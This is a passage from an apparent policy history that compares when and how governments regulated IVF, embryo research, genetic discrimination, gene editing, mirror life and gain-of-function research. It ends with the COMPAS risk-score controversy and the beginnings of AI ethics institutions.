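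In 1971 Edwards and a lawyer, David Sharpe, published a paper on the benefits and risks of this research, its legal and ethical problems, and how a society might oversee it. They thought scientists might have to "stir up public opinion, even lobby for laws before legislatures". The British government did not act on oversight for eleven years. Also in 1971, the Medical Research Council, a public research funder, turned down a grant application from Edwards and Steptoe. Its advisers worried about overpopulation and hardly thought of infertility as a medical problem, so they saw IVF as an experiment on people rather than a treatment. One referee also disliked Edwards's appearances on radio and television.

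Edwards wanted a public debate about IVF, but most leading scientists and doctors wouldn't seriously discuss its ethics until the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in Oldham on 25 July 1978. Robert Pollack, by contrast, had needed to persuade only one colleague about recombinant DNA.

Fertilisation outside the body therefore has a capability date of February 1969, and IVF as a treatment has one of July 1978. The earlier date suits rules on embryo research and the later one rules on clinics, though most IVF laws cover both research and clinics.

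### Britain's inquiry and its regulator

The British government set up an inquiry in July 1982, after newspapers had become uneasy about IVF and Conservative members of the House of Lords had asked for safeguards. Chadwick and Wilson (2018), in *The Emergence and Development of Bioethics in the UK*, also give a political reason. Margaret Thatcher's government distrusted professions that regulated themselves, and officials wanted an outsider in charge. Earlier governments had felt differently. In 1967 Maurice Pappworth published a book about dangerous experiments on hospital patients, and asked for a law under which committees with at least one outsider would examine research projects. Harold Wilson's Labour government left the matter to the medical profession. The lawyers, philosophers and theologians who discussed medical ethics in the 1960s and 1970s didn't try to regulate doctors either,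 according to *What Can History Do for Bioethics?*

This comparison is helpful because both cases come from one country, with the same Parliament and health service, but IVF may have worried voters more than research on patients did.

The philosopher Mary Warnock chaired the inquiry, whose fifteen other members came from fields such as medicine, law, theology and social work. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* reports that they considered evidence from about 300 experts and organisations and 695 submissions from the public. The committee never published this evidence or explained how it had affected the 64 recommendations, although *Could lessons from medical research ethics inform better conversations and governance*, an article on climate engineering, presents the inquiry as a model of transparent debate.

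The report came out in July 1984. Its main proposal was an independent authority that would license every IVF clinic and every project on human embryos, whoever paid for them. Its chair would be neither a doctor nor a scientist. Nobody would be allowed to keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. The primitive streak, a groove that marks where the body will form, appears at about that time. Unlicensed research would be a crime. Three committee members opposed all research on embryos, and four opposed creating embryos for research.

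Riley and Merrill (2005), in *Regulating Reproductive Genetics*, attribute much of the committee's success to its modest aims. The committee assumed that Britain needed some regulation and concentrated on designing a law, without trying to settle whether an embryo is a person. Warnock described the choice as between a ban and strict control, because she thought nobody was seriously proposing unrestricted research.

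In the autumn of 1984 most speakers in both Houses of the British Parliament opposed embryo research. Theodosiou and Johnson (2011), in *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD*, found an internal Medical Research Council memo from the week after the Lords debate of 31 October, when officials were already discussing a voluntary licensing scheme with the professional body for obstetricians. In February 1985 the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have outlawed the research. The bill failed only because the government gave it no more time. The Voluntary Licensing Authority began work in June 1985, almost seven years after Louise Brown's birth but about eight months after the Lords debate. The debate is more likely than the birth to have prompted its creation.

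Scientists also shifted their case for embryo research from mainly helping infertile couples to preimplantation genetic diagnosis, which means testing an embryo for an inherited disease before transferring it to the womb. Anne McLaren, an embryologist on Warnock's committee, wrote in July 1984 that couples should consider such testing only as a last resort, but by March 1985 she was writing that the means were "almost to hand". In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent when the pollsters mentioned eliminating genetic disease.

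Theodosiou and Johnson argue that the political fight helped create the technique. Edwards and a student showed in 1968 that they could test rabbit embryos in this way, but hardly anyone tried it in humans until 1986, after Powell challenged scientists to name the research his bill would stop. A new method of copying tiny amounts of DNA appeared around the same time, so politics was probably not the only cause. Still, the threat of a law seems to have sped up the technology, which is the reverse of cultural lag.

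In 1990, five days before the decisive Commons vote on embryo research, doctors in London announced the first pregnancies after genetic testing of embryos. The Commons backed the research by 364 to 193; the Lords had already done so by 234 to 80. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law on 1 November 1990, 21 years and 8 months after the 1969 paper on fertilising human eggs in vitro and 12 years and 3 months after the birth of Louise Brown, the first IVF baby. The regulator it created, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, began licensing in August 1991.

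Riley and Merrill think Parliament would almost certainly have banned embryo research if it had voted on a government bill in 1985. The delay therefore changed the content of the law. Whether this favours waiting depends on one's view of embryo research.

The Act makes it a crime to create or keep a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The chair, deputy chair and at least half of the members of the licensing authority must come from outside the field. Inspectors visit a clinic or laboratory before a committee decides on its licence. By August 2003 the authority had licensed 110 centres and 28 research projects. It usually punishes breaches by withdrawing a licence rather than prosecuting.

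One part of the Act was soon out of date. To prevent cloning, Parliament had banned replacing the nucleus of an embryo's cell, but the scientists who made Dolly put a nucleus into an egg instead. The authority said the Act still covered this, a court disagreed in 2001, and Parliament passed a short law against reproductive cloning within weeks. A higher court later agreed with the authority. Marchant would expect a detailed rule to fail like this, though the failure was easier to repair because a regulator already existed.

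### A missing board in the United States

The American response began sooner. Federal rules already barred the government from funding research on human IVF without approval from an Ethics Advisory Board, and in 1978 the health department appointed one with thirteen members, seven of them physicians. In May 1979, about ten months after Louise Brown's birth, the board found that the government could ethically support research on embryos up to 14 days old, five years before Warnock's committee chose the same limit. Researchers would need consent from the people who supplied the eggs and sperm, and would have to show that they couldn't reach their goal another way.

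The health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked for public comment and received more than 13,000 letters, most of them hostile and many apparently from organised campaigns. He left office that year, and his successor didn't pursue the matter. The board closed in 1980. *Bioethics Committees and Commissions*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes the closure partly to officials who couldn't see how the board's work differed from that of a new presidential commission.

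The rule requiring the board's approval stayed in force until 1993, so without a board the government couldn't fund any IVF research. Nobody in Congress had to vote for this ban, and anyone who wanted to end it had to revive a body that opponents of abortion disliked. Losing a review board can therefore stop research, but a list of institutions would show only that the United States had one fewer.

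After Congress repealed the rule, NIH appointed a panel on embryo research in 1994. The panel took so long that its report came out after elections had given Congress a majority hostile to the research. A bare majority of the panel would have allowed federal money for creating embryos in some studies. President Clinton ruled that out, and in 1996 Congress banned federal funding for embryo research altogether. Later Congresses kept renewing the ban.

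None of this applied to private clinics, which delivered the first American IVF baby in December 1981. A 1992 law asks clinics to report their success rates but sets no penalty for those that don't, and it forbids federal officials to use the programme to control medical practice. The profession's own guidelines are voluntary. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1995) observed that IVF had become standard treatment in America without enough scientific and ethical groundwork. Withholding public money had held back research that might have improved the treatment, but it had not restricted the treatment's use.

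### Victoria and Germany

Melbourne had one of the world's leading IVF teams, and Australia's first IVF baby was born there in 1980. The Victorian government appointed a committee under the law professor Louis Waller in 1982. Two years later the public learned that an American couple had died in a plane crash and left two frozen embryos at a Melbourne hospital without instructions. In November 1984 Victoria passed the Infertility (Medical Procedures) Act, generally regarded as the world's first IVF statute. The Act restricted treatment to approved hospitals, prohibited the creation of embryos purely for research, and set up a committee to examine proposed experiments.

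Parliament amended the Act before it took full effect in 1988, because scientists wanted to study eggs during the hours when fertilisation is still under way. Those who argue for waiting would expect a law passed early to need changes this soon.

Germany's first IVF baby was born in 1982, and in 1984 the federal ministers of justice and research appointed a commission under Ernst Benda, a former president of the Constitutional Court. Its November 1985 report would have tolerated embryo research in rare cases where the medical benefit was great, but the Embryo Protection Act of December 1990 allowed none. Under the Act, a doctor who fertilises an egg for any purpose except to make the woman it came from pregnant can go to prison for up to three years. The federal parliament had power over criminal law but no general power over reproductive medicine at the time, which helps explain why Germany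 got a list of crimes rather than a licensing authority like Britain's.

| Place | First official report | Time from Louise Brown's birth | Statute | Time from the 1969 paper | Time from Louise Brown's birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | May 1979 | 10 months | no licensing law | no end | no end |
| Victoria | September 1982 | 4 years 2 months | November 1984 | 15 years 9 months | 6 years 4 months |
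| Britain | July 1984 | 6 years | November 1990 | 21 years 8 months | 12 years 3 months |
| Germany | November 1985 | 7 years 4 months | December 1990 | 21 years 10 months | 12 years 5 months |

The United States comes first of the four countries when ranked by how quickly they produced advisory reports, but last when ranked by statutes. Its report came quickly because the advisers were already in place when the news broke, as they were for the later report on cloning.

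### Four explanations for the differences

Opposition to abortion can lead to either a ban or a deadlock, depending partly on how many people can block a bill. Abortion politics is the usual explanation for the American stalemate, and plenty of evidence supports it. The National Academies blame the conflict over abortion for the failure of several later ethics bodies and of attempts to revive the Ethics Advisory Board. Opponents of abortion were powerful in Britain too, as the vote on Powell's bill shows. The difference was that neither Thatcher nor her health secretary depended on them to stay in office, and that a British government with a secure majority decides which bills get time. An American bill has to get past a House, a Senate and a president who may all disagree. In Germany, where the Constitutional Court had ruled in 1975 that the state must protect unborn life, similar convictions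 led to a strict law.

A national health service might also make people readier to accept state control of clinics, but it doesn't seem to prompt regulation. Warnock's committee wanted the National Health Service to offer IVF, as UnHerd notes, and Riley and Merrill doubt that Americans would give up so much choice over their treatment. But the same health service had rationed dialysis without any committee, and in 2005 most British research on patients still had no official regulator. Britain's IVF law also covers private clinics.

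Professional self-interest explains the timing of Britain's voluntary scheme well, because scientists offered to be licensed just when Parliament seemed likely to criminalise their work. American fertility doctors had no such reason to seek licensing. They had already lost federal research money, which their clinics didn't need, and Riley and Merrill think they wrote their guidelines to avoid regulation rather than to prepare for it. Germany's medical association also issued guidelines in 1985, but these didn't prevent the legislature from imposing a ban.

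Historical memory matters most in Germany, where the experience of Nazi eugenics and medical experiments has made many people suspicious of any use of human life for research. *Bioethics Committees and Commissions* connects this "culture of remembrance" with the country's strict policies. This history explains the content of the German law much better than its timing, since the law came six weeks after Britain's far more permissive one. The same memory was also one reason Britain's Medical Research Council was so wary of Edwards and Steptoe in 1971.

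Four cases are too few to distinguish between this many causes. The three places that passed laws all had parliamentary governments and public health cover for nearly everyone. The United States had neither, so this comparison can't separate the two. Two other places show that neither feature guarantees an early law. Canada has a parliament and public health insurance, but it passed its IVF law only in 2004, after years of failed bills. New South Wales shares a border and a national health system with Victoria, but it passed its law in 2007, 23 years after Victoria did.

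Including more countries would add more causes. The British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years* points to government encouragement of births in Israel, religion in Italy and market forces in the United States. The four cases are stronger evidence against a single timetable for each technology. After the same birth, one country passed a statute in six years, while another still has none after almost half a century. A forecast of when AI laws will arrive therefore needs to specify the country.

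### How long ethics commissions last

An institution's founding date does not show whether it will still exist when people need it. The United States has created seven general bioethics commissions since 1974, and none lasted eight years.

| Commission | Dates | Created by | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Commission | 1974–1978 | Congress | its term ran out |
| Ethics Advisory Board | 1978–1980 | health department | the department closed it |
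| President's Commission | 1978–1983 | Congress | its term ran out after a three-month extension |
| Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee | 1985–1990 | Congress | deadlock over abortion |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission | 1995–2001 | President Clinton | it expired under President Bush |
| President's Council on Bioethics | 2001–2009 | President George W. Bush | President Obama dissolved it |
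| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues | 2009–2017 | President Obama | it lapsed as President Trump took office |

Some of these bodies started work well after they were founded. The President's Commission didn't begin until January 1980. The twelve members of Congress who supervised the Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, six from each party, took so long to appoint its members that it first met in September 1988, less than a week before its original mandate was due to expire. Congress then froze its funding. It was the country's only general bioethics commission between March 1983 and October 1995. The National Academies list AIDS and embryo research among the questions that went without effective public deliberation in those years.

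American law makes such lapses likely. Under a 1972 statute, a federal advisory committee ends after two years unless someone renews it or Congress has exempted it. A commission created by executive order also depends on the next president, who has little reason to keep a predecessor's advisers. Even the President's Commission, which Congress had created, suffered when President Reagan succeeded President Carter. Only three of its twenty-one members served throughout, its membership went from liberal to more mixed, and it struggled to get the money to finish its reports.

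The later commissions lasted longer than the early ones but had less power. Congress required the health secretary to respond to the National Commission's recommendations, and it set a similar requirement for the President's Commission. Riley and Merrill find nothing comparable for later commissions. They think this was deliberate, because politicians had become less willing to compromise and didn't want to be bound by advice they might dislike. Weak commissions may also be easier to tolerate, which would help explain why the later ones lasted longer, but seven cases are too few to test this.

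In *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), the bioethicist Arthur Caplan wrote that politicians judged every appointment by the candidate's views on abortion, and that President Bush had settled his policies on cloning and stem cells without waiting for his own council. Caplan wanted bodies such as the National Academies to choose most of a new commission's members, who would serve for longer than any president's term. He also advised the commission to begin with less controversial subjects and earn the public's trust before taking up cloning or embryos.

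Nobody adopted his plan. Neither the first Trump administration nor the Biden administration replaced the commission that ended in 2017. The closest equivalent was a board that the health department appointed in 2020 to advise on research with fetal tissue from abortions. It met once and recommended against funding 13 of 14 proposals, and the Biden administration disbanded it the next year.

Britain never had a general government commission of this kind. In 1991 a charity, the Nuffield Foundation, set up the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, which chooses its own subjects and members. It has no power over anyone, and ministers can ignore its reports, but its mandate doesn't end when the government changes. It was still publishing more than thirty years later. Since 1994 the foundation has shared the funding with the Wellcome Trust and the Medical Research Council, which spends public money,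 so the Nuffield Council isn't completely independent. But it is less likely to lose all three funders at once than a presidential commission is to lose one president's support.

Besides independence from government, permanent status and legal powers can help an ethics institution survive. France created a permanent national ethics committee in 1983, and it has outlived every American commission. After 2010, a new British government nearly abolished the country's IVF regulator to reduce the number of public bodies. It planned to give the regulator's work to others, but dropped the plan in 2013. Ministers couldn't let the regulator lapse, as American officials had done with the Ethics Advisory Board, because treatment without a licence is a crime in Britain, and thousands of patients would have lost their IVF if nobody could issue licences. The American board's closure hurt researchers who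 had not yet received any money.

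## Rules sought before the capability existed

The Ethics Advisory Board depended on US officials for its survival, and they closed it in 1980. In 1990, the government tried to make ethics research more secure by reserving a fixed share of a science budget for it, years before the science produced its main result.

### The genome project's ethics budget

The Human Genome Project and its ethics programme, ELSI (ethical, legal and social implications), began in October 1990. James Watson had promised ELSI 3 percent of NIH's genome budget. NIH soon raised this to 5 percent, and in 1993 Congress made 5 percent the legal minimum. ELSI's funding grew with the project, and no president had to reappoint anyone, so ELSI outlived both the project, which finished in April 2003, and the bioethics commissions of its time.

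Most of the money went to university scholars, who studied questions such as how people react to a bad test result and who else should see it. Grants like these produce articles and trained specialists, but not laws. In 1992 a House committee complained that the project had no good way to turn its ethics research into policy, and asked for an independent advisory body.

The programme did have a working group of outside experts, and in 1993 one of the group's task forces recommended that health insurers stop using genetic information to refuse people cover. In 1995 the group and a breast cancer coalition made more specific proposals. Congress enacted a small part of these the next year, when it barred group health plans from treating a gene variant as a pre-existing condition in someone who wasn't ill.

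A general law took much longer. Representative Louise Slaughter introduced a bill in 1995, and the Senate passed versions of it unanimously in 2003 and 2005, but House leaders never brought them to a vote. Employers and insurers argued that nobody had shown the problem existed, and few cases had in fact been documented. In the best-known case, a railway company had secretly ordered genetic tests on workers with wrist injuries, and it settled with the government in 2002. Democrats took control of the House in 2007, and President Bush signed the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act on 21 May 2008. It covers health insurance and employment, but not life, disability or long-term care insurance.

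The act came almost 18 years after the ethics programme began and five years after scientists finished sequencing the genome. Families with Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder, had waited even longer. Doctors had offered a predictive test for the disease since 1986, 22 years before these families got federal protection. The programme had given Congress a proposal, but there were so few known victims that Congress had no reason to hurry. Still, the law arrived before cheap genetic testing became common, so passing it early may have protected many people who never needed to complain.

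### Gene editing before the first edited babies

CRISPR is a method of editing genes that scientists adapted from a bacterial defence against viruses. A short strand of RNA guides an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme then cuts. When the cell repairs the cut, it may disable the gene or take in new DNA that the scientist supplied. In June 2012 Jennifer Doudna, Emmanuelle Charpentier and colleagues showed in a test tube that they could aim the enzyme at DNA of their choice, and by January 2013 several laboratories had used it in human cells.

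Editing an embryo would change nearly every cell of the resulting child, including the eggs or sperm, so later generations could inherit the change. NIH's gene therapy committee had refused to consider proposals for such editing since 1985, when nobody had a practical way to do it.

Doudna called a small meeting in Napa, California, in January 2015. Paul Berg played a key part in organising it, according to Blue and Hogan, and he modelled it on the 1975 Asilomar conference, but with more room for ethicists. In March the participants published advice that strongly discouraged any attempt to make an edited baby. In April, scientists in Guangzhou reported that they had edited human embryos that could never have developed into babies. They had injected 86 embryos, and only a few of the survivors carried the intended change.

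The American, British and Chinese academies held the first international summit on human gene editing in Washington that December. Its organisers concluded that clinical use would be irresponsible until scientists had settled the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" in favour. That month Congress also used a clause in a spending bill to forbid the FDA to consider any application to start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. No one can lawfully run such a trial without the FDA's permission, so the clause works as a ban, although Congress has to renew it with each budget. It took effect eleven months after Napa and before anyone had tried to make an edited baby.

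The US academies softened the advice in February 2017. In a new report, they accepted that trials might one day be permissible for serious diseases, if there was no reasonable alternative and oversight was strict. They no longer required broad consensus first.

### Why the guidelines did not stop He Jiankui

On 25 November 2018 journalists revealed that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited human embryos and that twin girls had been born from them. Three days later he defended the work at the second international summit on human genome editing in Hong Kong. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but washing the sperm before IVF already prevents infection, so the embryos had no disease to cure. The edits didn't match the natural variant known to protect people from HIV, and the girls' cells may not all have carried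 the same edits.

This clearly broke the academies' conditions. But an ambitious scientist could infer from a list of conditions that the work was no longer ruled out entirely, and He Jiankui apparently took the 2017 report as encouragement. He also wrote his own five ethical principles for embryo editing, which a journal published the day after the news broke and later retracted.

Neither the summit nor the academies had any power over a laboratory in Shenzhen. China's health ministry had told fertility clinics in 2003 not to alter the genes of embryos meant for pregnancy, but the rule carried no criminal penalty. Local review also failed, and a Chinese court later found that He Jiankui and his colleagues had forged the ethics approval. Martin Cline had also acted without valid approval when he tried gene therapy in 1980 without his review board's consent.

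Several American scientists had known of the plan. Some objected to him privately, but none is known to have alerted the authorities. Robert Pollack's telephone call stopped a dangerous experiment in 1971 because Berg took the objection seriously. A private objection doesn't stop someone determined to go ahead, and the guidelines listed no one else to contact.

### What the scandal set off

| Response | Date | Time from the news |
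|---|---|---|
| World Health Organization (WHO) announces an expert committee | December 2018 | weeks |
| Scientists from seven countries call for a moratorium | March 2019 | almost 4 months |
| Chinese court jails He Jiankui for three years | December 2019 | 13 months |
| Chinese criminal law on implanting edited embryos | March 2021 | 2 years 3 months |
| WHO committee publishes its framework | July 2021 | 2 years 8 months |

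The Chinese court had to convict He Jiankui of practising medicine without a licence, because editing embryos was not yet a crime. The new article in China's criminal code, which also covers cloned embryos, allows up to seven years in prison. It took effect almost nine years after the 2012 paper on CRISPR, but little more than two years after the scandal over his work. The American research law that followed the Tuskegee scandal had similar timing.

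WHO's framework is a guideline, and WHO can't punish anyone. But in response to the silence of He Jiankui's confidants, WHO recommended a confidential way to report suspected unethical or illegal experiments. It also asked for a public registry of trials.

Cobb writes in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* (2025) that heritable editing is illegal in most countries and that the most recent global summit, in 2023, opposed it. Investors have become interested anyway. Preventive, a San Francisco company, announced in October 2025 that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe. Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio were pursuing the same technology. The FDA clause prevents these companies from starting a pregnancy in the United States, so they have a reason to look for a more permissive country.

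In May 2025, before most of this was public, three organisations representing gene and cell therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. Their members treat patients with edits that are not passed on to children, and another scandal could damage that work too. The call has no legal force. Unlike Berg and his colleagues in 1974, the organisations were mostly asking for limits on other people's work.

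### The Asilomar anniversary

About 300 people from six continents met at Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the conference on recombinant DNA. The historian Luis Campos and the bioengineer Drew Endy brought in many of the groups missing in 1975, including social scientists, activists, Indigenous representatives and researchers from China and Africa. A fifth of the participants were young researchers.

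The meeting covered pathogens and weapons, AI in biotechnology, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and public involvement. Participants could not have agreed on all of this, and the organisers didn't ask them to. Instead, participants drafted statements called "entreaties", which needed endorsements from about 30 people to become public, and 27 did. Two entreaties on using biotechnology to revive extinct animals only set out the arguments on each side.

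The 1975 meeting could settle on one set of precautions because it had a single subject, a narrow group of participants and a funding agency waiting for its answer. In Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025), the microbiologist Michael Imperiale told NPR that so few people did the work in 1975 that they could keep it more or less under control. The tools are now cheap and widespread, and he doubts that such a meeting could happen again. He also thinks researchers shouldn't be the only ones to decide.

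The discussion was narrower than the invitation. Cobb, who attended, reports that nobody debated human genetic engineering or gain-of-function research, although the organisers had explicitly proposed gain-of-function research as a topic. Participants did discuss mirror life, and one entreaty was that nobody create it unless research "convincingly demonstrates that it would not pose severe risks".

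### Mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each. Chemists can make mirror versions of some proteins and pieces of DNA, and drug developers are interested in them because the body breaks them down slowly. A mirror organism would be made entirely of such molecules. Nobody has made one, but Glickstein (2026) estimates in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* that it could be possible in ten to thirty years.

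The property that makes mirror drugs attractive might make a mirror bacterium very dangerous. Immune defences, antibiotics and the viruses that infect bacteria all depend on molecules that fit the usual forms of other molecules. Ireland (2026) explains in *Danger in the mirror* that a mirror bacterium could probably still find food, since some nutrients have no left or right form. In the worst case, it would spread through people, crops and wild animals with little to stop it.

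Scientists first warned about mirror life in 1992, in a letter to *Science* advising anyone who hoped to make it to consider the matter "in detail before getting started". Funders either missed the advice or weren't worried. As late as 2019, the US National Science Foundation gave $4 million to a team that hoped to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European agencies paid for related work.

The second warning had far more effect. In December 2024, 38 scientists published an article in *Science* and a long technical report, which concluded that mirror bacteria should not be developed. Some of the scientists had worked towards mirror cells and given it up. Like the signatories of the 1974 moratorium letter, they were hard to dismiss as outsiders who didn't understand the research.

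Meetings followed in Paris, Manchester and Washington in 2025, and at an immunology conference and a health security conference in Kuala Lumpur in 2026. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Several American funders said they would not fund attempts to create mirror life. *Mirror Life*, from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, argues that international guardrails should be in place well before anyone could make such an organism. GCBR Organization Updates (2026), a newsletter for groups working on catastrophic biological risks, describes a joint statement in which an American and a Chinese arms control organisation agreed that such organisms should never be created.

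The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund has organised or supported much of this activity. People who co-wrote the 2024 warning convene meetings through it. It asked the US National Academies to hold their workshop on 29 September 2025, and it supported another in Washington four days later. It also provides the secretariat for an international group that is drafting policy recommendations, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. One of that group's four chairs, Margaret Hamburg, also co-chaired the WHO committee on gene editing. Relying so heavily on one organisation has probably made the response faster, but it also means that people who were already alarmed have largely set the agenda, which is Jasanoff and Hurlbut's complaint about the first Asilomar.

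The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* notes that some researchers think it unwise to call for moratoriums so long before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work on a mirror bacterium, but it is less certain that the bacterium could evade the immune system, partly because the sugars that immune systems use to recognise intruders already vary in handedness between species.

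This looks like Collingridge's dilemma, since the technology is still easy to control but little is known about its effects. But Collingridge assumed that people learn the effects only by deploying the technology, which may not be true here. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, wants laboratories to test whether immune cells respond to mirror molecules, an experiment that wouldn't bring anyone closer to building a mirror organism.

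Almost nobody defends making a whole mirror bacterium, but it is harder to agree on where research should stop short of that. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image copy of the cell's protein-making machinery, could make useful drugs more cheaply, but it would also remove an obstacle to mirror life. Fady would prefer that nobody built one, though he could accept it if no one ever put it into a cell. At a Geneva panel reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), Gérard Escher argued for clear, narrow red lines rather than a sweeping framework meant to anticipate every danger.

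In February 2026, Fady was disappointed that no major scientific body had imposed even the simplest moratorium on research meant to lead directly to mirror life. Five months later, the US government stopped funding the creation of mirror organisms through a footnote to a policy on a much older controversy.

### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe a new or stronger ability. The dispute is about experiments that might make a microbe spread more easily or cause worse disease. Virologists who defend this work hope to learn which natural viruses could start a pandemic and to prepare vaccines. Critics think an accident or deliberate misuse could cause the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

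In 2011 scientists announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. *Regulating Dangerous Research* (Yandell) recounts that researchers on the virus then voluntarily halted their work until January 2013. The government issued its first policy on such research on 29 March 2012, a few months after the controversy began. Officials could order safeguards. If milder measures were not enough, they could classify the research or end its funding, the Federation of American Scientists explained (FAS 2012).

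Since then the rules have changed repeatedly:

- In September 2014 the government told federally funded institutions how to oversee research on 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins. In October, after accidents in federal laboratories, it paused funding for experiments that might make influenza and two other respiratory viruses more dangerous.
- In 2017 the White House issued guidance on reviewing such projects one at a time, and NIH ended the pause that December.
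- In May 2024 a broader policy replaced the earlier ones. The COVID-19 pandemic had prompted it, along with concern about American-funded work on bat viruses in Wuhan, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024).
- On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, President Trump ordered a stricter replacement and suspended funding for potentially dangerous projects.

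The order allowed 120 days to write the replacement, but the White House missed that deadline by more than ten months. In the meantime 40 projects were on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These figures come from *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网. Reason (2025) quoted Bryce Nickels, a former NIH adviser who had reviewed the drafts and saw no practical reason for missing the deadline.

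*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) ends federal funding for seven broad kinds of "dangerous gain-of-function" research, the first of which includes creating mirror organisms. If a project might fall into one of the seven categories, the scientist and a university committee first weigh its risks and benefits. A single independent body then advises the funding agency on whether the work counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. That body may also audit up to a quarter of the projects whose leaders declared they had nothing to review. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current grants and be barred from federal life science funding for up to five years.

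Earlier policies relied on reviewing such work, and NIH's director called this one the first explicit prohibition. Its critics include the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has campaigned for stricter rules but thinks the wording is so vague that officials could be too permissive or too restrictive. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to tell universities how to comply, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept the suspended projects on hold until the agency's own requirements were ready.

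The policy has the same gap as the recombinant DNA guidelines of 1976. A university with federal grants must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but need not stop it, and a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight. According to the policy itself, covering everyone would take a statute. Congress has received several bills, including one for a permanent board to review risky projects, but has passed no general ban. No government has yet legislated against mirror life research either.

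Fifteen years after the bird flu announcement, American laboratories are on their fifth set of rules. The early rules needed revision, as those who argue for waiting would expect, but better knowledge of the hazards explains only some of the changes. The others followed laboratory accidents, a pandemic and a change of president. NIH relaxed its rules on recombinant DNA as experiments proved harmless, but nobody can easily show that a rare catastrophe won't happen.

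### Which early efforts became binding

| Early effort | Binding rule | Time between them | Who has to obey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics programme, October 1990 | health insurance law, August 1996 | almost 6 years | group health plans |
| Genome ethics programme, October 1990 | genetic discrimination act, May 2008 | almost 18 years | health insurers and most employers |
| Bird flu researchers' halt, January 2012 | US funding policy, March 2012 | 2 months | federally funded researchers |
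| Napa meeting, January 2015 | US budget clause, December 2015 | 11 months | the FDA, and so anyone who needs its approval |
| Napa meeting, January 2015 | Chinese criminal law, March 2021 | 6 years 2 months | everyone in China |
| Mirror life warning, December 2024 | US funding policy, July 2026 | 19 months | recipients of federal life science money |

The three fastest rules all work through federal funding. An agency can change the terms of its grants without a vote in Congress, and a clause in a budget passes with the budget. The laws covering private employers or clinics took six years or more. The summit statements, WHO's framework, UNESCO's recommendation and the Asilomar appeals have not become binding, except where a national government enacted something similar.

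An early start also helped most where people had little to lose from a ban. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group was known to be building a mirror organism when the US government stopped funding work on them. Employers and insurers, by contrast, had money at stake in genetic discrimination and held up the law against it for over a decade.

If the forecasts are right, the mirror life rule will precede the capability by perhaps ten to thirty years, a longer lead than any other binding rule in these cases. The rule took only 19 months from the second warning, but 34 years from the first, a letter of 1992.

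## AI ethics principles, boards and laws

The US government stopped funding work to build mirror organisms when nobody was known to be building one. By contrast, AI ethics institutions mostly deal with software that companies were already selling, in some cases for years before outsiders examined it.

AI has no single capability date because the name covers many techniques that began to work at different times, but two dates are useful. In September 2012 a program called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at labelling photographs, and many researchers concluded that neural networks, which learn from examples, were the approach to pursue. On 30 November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose system, to the public.

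### Risk scores, Facebook data and ChatGPT

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS, software that American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to commit another crime. The software dated from 1998 and was unrelated to AlexNet. In one Florida county, COMPAS had rated about 45 percent of the Black defendants who did not reoffend as medium or high risk, compared with about 23 percent of the white ones. The company that sold COMPAS replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for Black and white defendants.

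Both sides could be right. Suppose two groups have 100 people each, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B will reoffend. The software flags 50 people in group A, of whom 30 reoffend, and 20 people in group B, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, 60 percent of flags are correct and the software catches 60 percent of reoffenders. But it wrongly flags 20 of the 50 people in group A who won't reoffend, or 40 percent, and only 8 of the 80 in group B, or 10 percent. When groups reoffend at different rates, imperfect software can't make all of these percentages equal. A developer who has promised to be fair still has to decide which percentages matter.

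Like the Tuskegee story, the COMPAS story exposed an existing practice. It became the standard example in AI ethics, but this time Congress passed no law in response.

The European Union adopted its general data protection law in 2016, and the European Commission announced its expert group on AI eight days before the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke in March 2018. A former employee of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, told newspapers that it had used the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their permission. People sometimes credit the scandal with Europe's rules on data and AI, but the law and the expert group both came first. The scandal probably made both seem more urgent.

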